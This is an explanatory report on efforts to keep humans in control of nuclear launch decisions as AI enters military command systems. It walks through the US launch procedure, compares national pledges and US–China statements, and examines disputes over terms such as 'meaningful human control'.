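# Human control over nuclear launch decisions as an international norm for AI

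## How a nuclear launch is decided

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But none of the nine voted for a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution that called for the same thing.

The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All but Israel and North Korea appear in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a collection of official statements. The wording of the pledge to keep humans in control of launch decisions varies by state, but the worry behind it is much the same. As militaries bring artificial intelligence (AI) into their operations, some part of the decision to use a nuclear weapon could pass to a machine. The Association finds no agreed definitions, and no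 active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the pledge into practice. What the pledge rules out therefore depends a good deal on what people and machines already do in a launch.

### NC3 and the people in it

In every known arrangement, a national leader or group of leaders gives the launch order and a chain of people carries it to the launchers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that make this possible are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the US version has 250 separate systems. These include warning satellites and radars, communications satellites hardened against attack, and airborne command posts that could take over if an enemy destroyed the ones on the ground.

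In US doctrine, "nuclear command and control" (NC2) means the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the equipment and organization through which he exercises it. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, lists five functions of NC2 in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces to carry them out. The distinction between NC2 and NC3 is useful for thinking about AI because a better radar algorithm changes NC3 without changing anyone's authority, while software that ranks strike options affects the decision itself. Shanahan adds that many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into NC3 without being part of it.

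Nuclear command systems are meant to ensure that weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. These aims conflict, and the political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) uses the dilemma to compare all nine nuclear-armed states. The usual remedy is a two-person rule, which requires at least two people to agree on a step before it can happen. The rule works because a president has the authority to order a launch but not the physical ability to carry one out, while the crews have the ability but not the authority.

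### One decision, stage by stage

The United States is the best-documented case. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the US launch procedure, partly from interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), and Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff. The system was shaped by a scenario in which the military wakes the president to report incoming missiles.

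Much of the work happens long before a launch decision. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. This produces a set of ready-made strike options. STRATCOM updates these options continually. If Russia dismantles missile silos under a treaty, for instance, planners remove those silos from the target list.

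In a crisis, the first step is detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines almost as soon as a missile leaves the ground. Ground stations process the data and pass it to STRATCOM in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can find the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. The military wants evidence from both satellites and radars, a practice it calls dual phenomenology, because the two sources are independent and rely on different physics, so a fault in one is unlikely to show up in the other. But a president short of time may decide before any radar data is available.

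Assessment is a human judgment about that evidence. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Whether the report goes further up the chain of command depends on that confidence, other intelligence, and whether the United States is already in a crisis with the country concerned. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that confidence can be very high but that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty."

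Consultation starts with an emergency conference. Senior people normally join first and bring in the president if they think it necessary. In a massive surprise attack, the officers on duty would probably connect him at once. The commander of U.S. Strategic Command would brief the president on the options, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff might advise him, though any of the three could be out of reach. If the president wants to discuss a strike, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference, which the duty officer at the Pentagon command center runs.

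The US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its paper on launch authority. Sources disagree about the defense secretary's role. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the order goes through the secretary. William Perry, a former defense secretary, says it can go straight to the commanders and that the secretary cannot stop it. Lewis and Tertrais describe both accounts without settling the question.

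A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football," that contains the strike options in a "black book." After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a quick decision, officials cut it down to something a former aide likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can choose one of these options, ask STRATCOM for a new one, or wait. Planners can produce a new option fairly quickly if it involves few weapons, but not if it involves hundreds. Analysts commonly estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

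To authenticate the order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit." The code proves his identity but does not unlock the weapons. The Pentagon command center then turns his choice into an encrypted Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the plan, the launch time, authentication codes for the crews and the codes that unlock the weapons. Transmission takes about a minute.

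The crews carry out the order after comparing the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part, and the missiles are ready to launch about 15 minutes after the order. Land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) can launch in as little as two minutes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys together. Two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse. No one can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

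These arrangements guard well against an unauthorized launch but much less well against an unwise one. The crews have little room to question an order, and the voting rule is designed so that a launch can proceed despite some refusals. There is more room for questions if the president starts the process when no attack is in progress. The steps are the same, but there is no incoming missile to limit the time, and Kehler said he would have used that time to ask why the conversation was happening at all. Service members must refuse illegal orders and obey legal ones.

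Other nuclear states differ mainly in how many people share the decision. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) place France and Russia closest to the American model and find that decisions are more collective in Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, where prime ministers or councils decide. China's practice also seemed collective, though perhaps less so under Xi Jinping. North Korea's leader can order a strike alone, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Russia is harder to classify than this suggests, because its president, defense minister and chief of the general staff all have access to the codes. In *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017), the Union of Concerned Scientists describes a Russian system meant to stop any one person from giving the launch command, but could not determine whether all three must take part.

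### Launching on warning or absorbing the attack

A state under nuclear attack can launch on warning, which means retaliating in response to sensor reports before any warhead has exploded. Or it can "ride out" the attack and strike back with the forces that survive.

The argument for launching on warning is mostly about ICBMs, which sit in fixed silos and may be lost if the president waits. The argument against it is that the warning may be false, as several were during the Cold War. A US president can wait, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea may well survive. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the country need not rely on launching under attack. Perry and his co-author Tom Collina, quoted by Knight-Boyle, reply that high alert and vulnerable missiles push the president toward launching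 anyway. Both sides accept that the president may wait, but they disagree about what a frightened person with a few minutes to decide would do. A machine that delivered a faster or more confident warning would affect that decision.

An intermediate proposal, called "decide under attack," would have the president order retaliation while the incoming missiles were in the air but set a later time for carrying it out. Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt it, because it raises problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies.

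### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

Computers have been part of this chain since the Cold War, and most of them follow instructions that programmers wrote out in full. A simple program might raise an alert whenever a heat signature passes a set threshold. If the alert is false, engineers can in principle trace the path from input to output to find out why the program raised it. Perimeter, the semi-automatic retaliation system that Russia inherited from the Soviet Union, uses this older kind of automation.

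In machine learning, developers give a program a large number of examples instead of writing rules for it. During training, the program adjusts many internal numbers, called parameters, until they capture the patterns in the data, and it then applies them to new cases. People generally cannot turn the parameters back into rules that make sense. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* adds that the method is basically statistical, so a trained system can report that a signal resembles earlier launches but cannot explain what caused it. The system also depends on its data, which is a problem here because no one has sensor records of a large nuclear attack.

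Large language models, the machine learning systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on a large fraction of the text on the internet. They summarize, draft and answer questions, so a leader's staff would be more likely to use them than a radar crew would. In September 2025 Shanahan considered them "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that improvement applies more to their brittleness than to their opacity.

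No country has disclosed how much machine learning its NC3 already contains. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, although he thought it likely to happen within a decade. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 US-Chinese statement about human control while in government, writes that most American upgrades replace analog equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. She lists planning systems, the merging of intelligence data and early warning as likely exceptions. Those exceptions cover a fair part of what happens before the president speaks, so the two accounts agree less than they first appear to.

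### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussion of human control describes the human as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a person authorizes the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without a person authorizing the action or watching to stop it.

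The "loop" vocabulary comes from conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association cites a definition that the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, under which a weapon with a human in the loop requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets." The department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) does not use the loop phrases, but its glossary has close equivalents. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets a human operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator." This second category includes human-supervised weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement. The 2023 version of the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator," as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed, though the 2012 glossary had already defined an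 operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot, provided that a person selects what to hit. By the same logic, software could do everything up to the president's choice and a human would still be in the loop. In a nuclear launch, the president authorizes the strike, officers in the Pentagon check and send the order, and crews turn the keys. A state could automate one of these steps and still truthfully say that a human is in the loop at another.

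### Where a machine could enter

A machine could play four roles in this process. It could inform people by detecting launches or merging data from several sensors. It could recommend action by proposing targets or ranking responses. It could decide, if a state let it choose a strike or respond automatically once certain conditions were met. It could transmit an order by checking it and passing it on, in the extreme case directly to the missiles. The table applies these four roles to the American procedure.

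| Stage | What people do now | What a machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, before any crisis | Planners choose targets and write strike options; lawyers review them | Recommend targets, flight paths and options |
| Detection | Operators run the satellites and radars | Inform: spot and track launches |
| Assessment | Warning teams judge how likely an attack is | Inform: merge sensor data and estimate the likelihood |
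| Consultation | Commanders and advisers brief the president | Inform or recommend: summarize intelligence, predict the enemy's response, rank options |
| The leader's choice | The president picks an option, asks for another or waits | Decide: select a strike, or trigger one under preset conditions |
| Authentication | Officers check the president's code | Transmit: confirm that the order is valid |
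| Transmission | The Pentagon command center encrypts and sends the order | Transmit: compose and route the message |
| Execution | Crews check the codes and turn their keys | Transmit: pass the launch command to the missiles without a crew |

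## What the nuclear-armed states have promised

A promise of human control can cover only the leader's decision, or it can also cover the warning he receives beforehand and the crews who carry out his order. The seven states that have made such promises differ on how much of this process they cover, and the United States has itself used several versions.

### How the pledge began

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, recommended that key states each adopt a policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons." According to the Arms Control Association, the commission also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China about how AI might affect stability in a crisis.

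Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House, where in mid-2021 he suggested a public statement that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast conversation, he recalls that Defense Department officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would do such a thing. By his account, the statement got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's main nuclear policy document, almost because the department was busy with bigger disputes. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, similarly recalls that people who worked on nuclear weapons were worried about late and expensive modernization programs, and that few could see what AI would change. The statement went into a paragraph about unintended escalation, and it seems to have started as an easy precaution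 against something the Pentagon had no plan to do.

McGuire calls "no AI in NC3," a common shorthand for the pledge, "profoundly wrong." He expects AI to spread throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and to be very useful in early warning. He had in mind a limit on AI's role in the decision to use a weapon.

Britain committed itself publicly before the United States and France did. It published its pledge in June 2022 and urged other nuclear states to make similar ones. The three allies issued a joint version in August, and the American review came out in October. Vaddi, however, credits the United States with going first among the five states that the Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom), and has Britain and France following later in 2022. The American wording may be older than its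 publication, given when McGuire made his proposal.

### The statements side by side

The quotations below come from the Arms Control Association's collection. The Russian one is an unofficial machine translation.

| State | Date and document | Key words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | June 2022, Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
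| United States, United Kingdom, France | August 2022, working paper for the NPT Review Conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint statement of policy |
| United States | October 2022, Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" use | Policy of the Biden administration |
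| United States and China | November 2024, meeting of Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Joint affirmation by two leaders; not a treaty |
| United States (Congress) | Defense act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Statute, worded as a statement of policy |
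| Pakistan | Reply to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 | "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports" | Diplomatic submission |
| China | November 2025, white paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | National policy |
| India | February 2026, statement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement by the foreign secretary |
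| Russia | 2026, national report to the NPT Review Conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report |
| United States | May 2026, national report to the NPT Review Conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | National report |
| France | 2026, national report to the NPT Review Conference | Refers back to the commitment of August 2022 | National report |

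None of these promises is a treaty. Section 1638 is the only one that a legislature enacted, and it states US policy and what AI "should not" do, which is weaker than a prohibition. The Biden administration went further within the executive branch. In October 2024, a national security memorandum barred using AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. Such a memorandum binds officials, but a later president can withdraw it.

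The 2022 review has the same weakness because it was one administration's policy. Early in 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute pointed out in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that the Trump administration had published no nuclear posture review in 2025 and that its AI Action Plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation. She thought American policy might be changing. In May the administration restated the pledge in its NPT report, which settled at least the immediate question. The United States told the conference that it had held a voluntary side event to discuss the report.

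The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on using nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. The new guidance would be an obvious place to repeat the commitment to human control, and it would be worth noticing if the commitment were left out.

The American, Russian and French reports remain three national statements, each in its own words. The NPT conference could have turned them into a shared text, but it ended without agreement on any text. After diplomats from 130 states had spent four weeks in New York, the conference president announced on May 22 that they could not reach consensus on an eight-page draft. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the failure to disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States.

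### Promises about the decision only

The narrowest promises, including India's and the one Biden and Xi affirmed, cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could handle every step before and after the leader's decision without breaking them.

India's promise is short, but its future tense makes it firm. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri said that decisions "will remain" under human control. The promise was unexpected. In a study published the same month, Saalman found India's AI task forces and envoys reluctant to discuss nuclear applications at all, "much less commitments." Official Indian publications on military AI dealt mainly with conventional tasks, such as watching the border with uncrewed systems.

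Pakistan's statement is similar in scope but makes a weaker commitment. It notes that some states have committed themselves to meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, supports the principle in general terms, and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In treaty language, that phrase means the five powers recognized by the NPT, which do not include Pakistan. The statement does not describe Pakistan's own practice. Pakistan also endorsed the broader wording of the Blueprint for Action, the declaration from the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, as did the United States, Britain and France. The phrase "meaningful human control" is disputed, and Russia opposes its use in international agreements.

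### Promises about the warning and the launch

The joint paper of August 2022 covers much more of the launch process, including "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. Informing must include the satellite and radar reports, the warning teams' judgment and the briefing to the leader. Executing must include checking the order, sending it and turning the keys. Under this wording, an automatic link from the president's order to the missiles would break the promise even if the president had made the choice himself.

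How much further the wording applies depends on the meaning of "critical," and the three governments did not list which actions are critical. A radar operator's report during an attack would surely count. A target list that software helped compile two years earlier is a harder case, although the president may be choosing from options based on it.

The wording requires human control and involvement in these steps but does not exclude AI from any of them. A program could, for example, sort sensor data for an officer to check. McGuire's enthusiasm for AI in early warning is therefore compatible with the American text, but only if the officer's check is more than a formality.

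In section 1638, Congress protected a principle that covers a different part of the process, the execution of the president's decisions. The principle requires "positive" human action. Read plainly, this means that someone has to do something for a launch to go ahead, and that a failure to object is not enough. That would rule out a launch with a human only on the loop, but the principle places no comparable requirement on the warning that prompts the order.

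### Promises about ending nuclear use

Only the United States has promised human involvement in decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start. Both the 2022 review and the 2026 report include this promise. In practice, stopping has to mean holding back the weapons that have not yet been launched. A system that kept carrying out a strike plan after the president had ordered a halt would violate the American pledge. It might not violate the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on, because a human had made the decision to use the weapons.

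This part of the promise would matter most in a war that had already gone nuclear, which is also where the people who worked on the policy are least sure of it. In his conversation with Vaddi on ChinaTalk, McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision. Once the weapons are flying, he says, "all bets are off," and AI might be making many decisions, perhaps including some about nuclear use. His forecast may be right, but the American pledge covers more than the first decision, since its text applies "in all cases" and extends to the end of the fighting.

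Vaddi raises a related difficulty: the president might approve a single strike option, and autonomous weapons already in the region would then find and hit the targets it contains. The president would have made the decision without approving each strike. Vaddi is thinking decades ahead and stresses that no American nuclear delivery system has this kind of autonomy today. Still, the wording does not settle whether one approval would be enough. McGuire would be comfortable for now with a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons, because the military gain from them might be small.

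The wording also changed slightly between the two American texts. The 2022 review put a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions, while the 2026 report puts one in the loop "for informing and executing" them. A strict reader could argue that the older text requires a person at every critical step and the newer one requires only a person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 report as a reaffirmation, and the change may have been meant only to shorten the sentence. But a later government that wanted more automation would find it easier to reconcile with the newer text.

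### Wordings that are harder to place

Britain's 2022 strategy promises "political" control of the weapons themselves at all times, which would include the long periods when nobody is considering a launch. The word "political" suggests that ministers, not only officers, must hold that control. The promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems," so the strategy plainly allows for AI in those systems. On its own, the strategy would leave the handling of warnings rather vague, but the joint paper that Britain signed two months later filled much of that gap.

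Russia's statement is the most novel from any of the five NPT powers, because Russia had apparently said nothing like it before. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control over weapons with AI was "an important constraint," and that the human who decides to use force is responsible for it. Those remarks covered weapons in general, and the 2026 report applied the idea to nuclear weapons. It says that under Russian doctrine the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and it describes human involvement as "an absolute constant" in the face of technological progress. *Messages from Moscow*, a Strategic Simplicity newsletter, calls this the first Russian commitment of its kind known to its author and describes it as encouraging.

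The Russian wording is broad, since "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover everything from storage to launch. It is also loose, because a "decisive" human role implies that machines may have a role too, and the report does not divide the work between them. The translation in Strategic Simplicity differs slightly from the machine translation, with Russia ensuring "decisive human involvement and judgment," but it is just as loose. The passage describes what Russia says it already does and, unlike India's, makes no promise about the future.

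Israel and North Korea do not appear in the Arms Control Association's collection, and neither is known to have made the pledge. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a pledge about launching them. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces instead provides, at least on paper, for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system.

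### The sentence that Biden and Xi shared

After 2022 the Biden administration spent about two years getting a similar statement from China. GZERO Media reported that Chinese officials had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months and did not want to make a public declaration. McGuire says that China is rarely willing to discuss nuclear policy, and that the Americans had the Chinese in mind when they drafted their own sentence.

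Presidents Biden and Xi met for 90 minutes in Lima on November 16, 2024, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House as saying that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." That wording does not cover informing or executing the decision, or ending nuclear use. It also does not mention AI by name, although the leaders separately stressed the need for care in developing AI for military purposes.

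Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that neither the United States nor China had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and that human control was a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start (*Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, The Star, 2024). Many headlines called the result of Biden's meeting with Xi an agreement. Vaddi, who worked on arms control in that administration, does not call it one, and his more modest description is probably right. He counts it as a success that the same sentence on human control appeared in both governments' summaries of the meeting, and he takes this as evidence that they share the same intent.

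China has not built on the 2024 sentence since. Its white paper of November 2025 requires human control over "all relevant weapons systems," which Saalman identifies as a return to the language China used at the United Nations in 2021. The Arms Control Association lists the white paper among China's commitments without remarking on the change. Saalman's reading seems more useful because China can decide which systems are relevant under the white paper, although it did not withdraw the 2024 sentence and "relevant" systems could well include nuclear ones. She adds that China has not made clear what it means by human control and publishes too little about its command system for outsiders to tell at which stages that control would apply.

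The United States asks for human control in nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. Saalman observes that it is not obvious which standard applies to an aircraft or missile that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Xi raised human control again at the White House on September 24, 2026, but in much more general terms, saying that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control." Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails (*'Under human control'*, 2026).

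During the visit, the governments did set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two accounts differ even on the dialogue's name. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI."

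Nuclear weapons appear only once in that Chinese list, in an item about Iran. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That could help in a nuclear crisis, whether or not AI caused it, but it sets no rule about who makes launch decisions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the AI part as an understanding to make good use of the dialogue and prevent the misuse of AI. In October he repeated Xi's formula about human control to two American visitors, again without mentioning nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls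 for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, just back from the trip, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI); SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"; and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

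These versions set different rules. The first covers every military decision in which AI has a part, which would include much routine work, while the other two cover only major actions. The first also assumes that the machine makes the decision and a human is "involved" in it. Involvement is a lower standard than control, because an officer who passes on a machine's order without being able to question it is involved but does not have control.

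China's account is shorter and less detailed. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal and does not report that Trump accepted it. The remarks it attributes to Trump are about Taiwan and relations between the two countries. Military uses of AI are not mentioned.

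| | Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Bessent on Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xinhua on Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What humans must do | Control the decision | Be involved | Keep AI under control |
| What it applies to | The use of nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or major military actions | AI in general |
| Are nuclear weapons named? | Yes | No | No |
| Form | Affirmation by both leaders, in a published statement | One official's television interview | China's published summary, as a statement by Xi |

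Neither account of Shenzhen names nuclear weapons. If Bessent's is accurate, the agreement would still cover a nuclear strike, which is a major military action by any definition. But the evidence for his account is thin, resting on his own interview with CNBC. Xinhua's summary contains no such agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

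The leaders may have reached an oral understanding about military AI that China chose not to publicize, or Bessent may have described Xi's general formula as a more specific promise than Xi meant to make. The public record does not show which. Either way, the Lima sentence is still the two governments' clearest joint statement about nuclear decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

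## What counts as human control of a nuclear decision

Biden and Xi affirmed "human control" in Lima but did not define it. Other governments have promised a human "in the loop," "political control" or "positive human actions." Officials and advocates often use these phrases interchangeably, but a launch system could satisfy one and not another.

### Five descriptions of the human role

The phrase "in the loop" describes only a person's place in a process. An inspector could in principle find that place on a diagram, but not how carefully the person does the job. The King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* found the phrase only once in the US Defense Department's strategy and policy, in the nuclear pledge of 2022. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for avoiding the phrase elsewhere,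 which is that it suggests someone interacts with a weapon continuously from launch to impact. That is close to impossible in practice.

The White House has also used the phrase in a rule for federal agencies, which, according to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), forbids AI intended to remove the "human in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Because the rule covers only AI intended to remove the human, it would not apply to a system that keeps an officer in place but gradually makes him unnecessary. DiNapoli would prefer that the Defense Department adopt "meaningful human control."

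The phrase "meaningful human control" sets a standard for the quality of that control. It comes from the debate about autonomous conventional weapons, where its supporters wanted a standard that would exclude someone who presses a button only because of a prompt on a screen. Su and colleagues trace one early version to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which asked that humans keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes meaningful human control the first of its five principles for using AI in the nuclear field.

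The United States prefers the term "human judgment" for conventional weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander can exercise that judgment in advance by picking an area, a period and a type of target, even if the weapon then acts alone for hours. Control, by contrast, implies that someone can still affect what happens next. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft that would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

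Britain's "political control" is less about machines than about which humans are in charge.

"Positive human actions" is the narrowest and most concrete phrase. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, lists three things that AI should not compromise: the functioning of weapons systems, "the validation of communications from command authorities," and the principle that carrying out the president's decisions requires "positive human actions." Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, said on ChinaTalk that he thinks a field commander would also have to be in the loop if the president had delegated the decision to that commander. This is a generous reading, because the statute mentions only "decisions by the President."

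Two advocacy groups have described section 1638 as going further than it does. Encode helped develop the provision, and its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the provision maintains "human judgment" over critical decisions. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says the section directs that nuclear weapons be kept under "meaningful human control." Neither phrase appears in the section, which mentions human action only in carrying out the president's decisions.

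### Russia's objection to the terms

Russia accepts human control as "an important constraint" but rejects most of the terms used to describe it. In its submission to the United Nations on military AI, Russia objects to "meaningful human control," to talk of forms or degrees of human involvement, to a standard of control and judgment that varies with context, and to requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It argues that such categories "have no general relation to law" and only politicize the discussion. Russia's earlier submission, on autonomous weapons alone, objected to only the first two, and neither document is about nuclear weapons.

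Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that nobody has agreed on what the new terms add to it. In its view, states could therefore use the terms to sort weapons into "good" and "bad" according to political preference, so each state should choose its own forms of control. The argument is partly sound, because a government can hardly comply with a standard, or accuse another of breaking it, if nobody knows what the standard requires.

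However, Russia's account of control is loose. Russia wants a human operator "or the upper-level control system" to be able to step in and shut a weapon down, but does not specify that this system must be a person. It also allows control "by means other than direct control," such as reliable components, testing, trained operators, and limits on targets, area and duration.

The Red Cross takes the opposite view of the disputed words. In a working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) argues that requirements such as predictability and explainability are ways for armies to comply with the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Other supporters of new rules argue that humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, as ThePrint reported from the talks, so somebody has to specify which person answers for what a machine does.

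There are two further replies to Russia's complaint. First, law often uses open standards. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and no treaty defines either word numerically. Second, Russia's 2026 nuclear statement has the same defect. Strategic Simplicity quotes its phrase "decisive human involvement and judgment", which no treaty defines, and "decisive" is itself a degree of human involvement.

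At the Geneva talks in September 2026, the chairman acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms as agreed in law, and he added explanations of what those terms required, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group then adopted its report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. At the next meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia welcomed the report and repeated that states should decide the forms of control for themselves. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

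The wording also seems to have changed. In its draft of the previous December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control." Turkey's statement refers to "control and human judgment." If the final text keeps Turkey's word order, a strict reader could say that only the judgment has to be human.

The Red Cross reply is also weaker for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. Under the law of targeting, an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause excessive harm. A strike on a remote missile silo might conceivably meet both requirements, but the pledge would still forbid it if a machine gave the order. Human control of nuclear weapons therefore needs its own definition, and Su and colleagues suggest that states discuss it separately from autonomous weapons.

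### Five conditions for control

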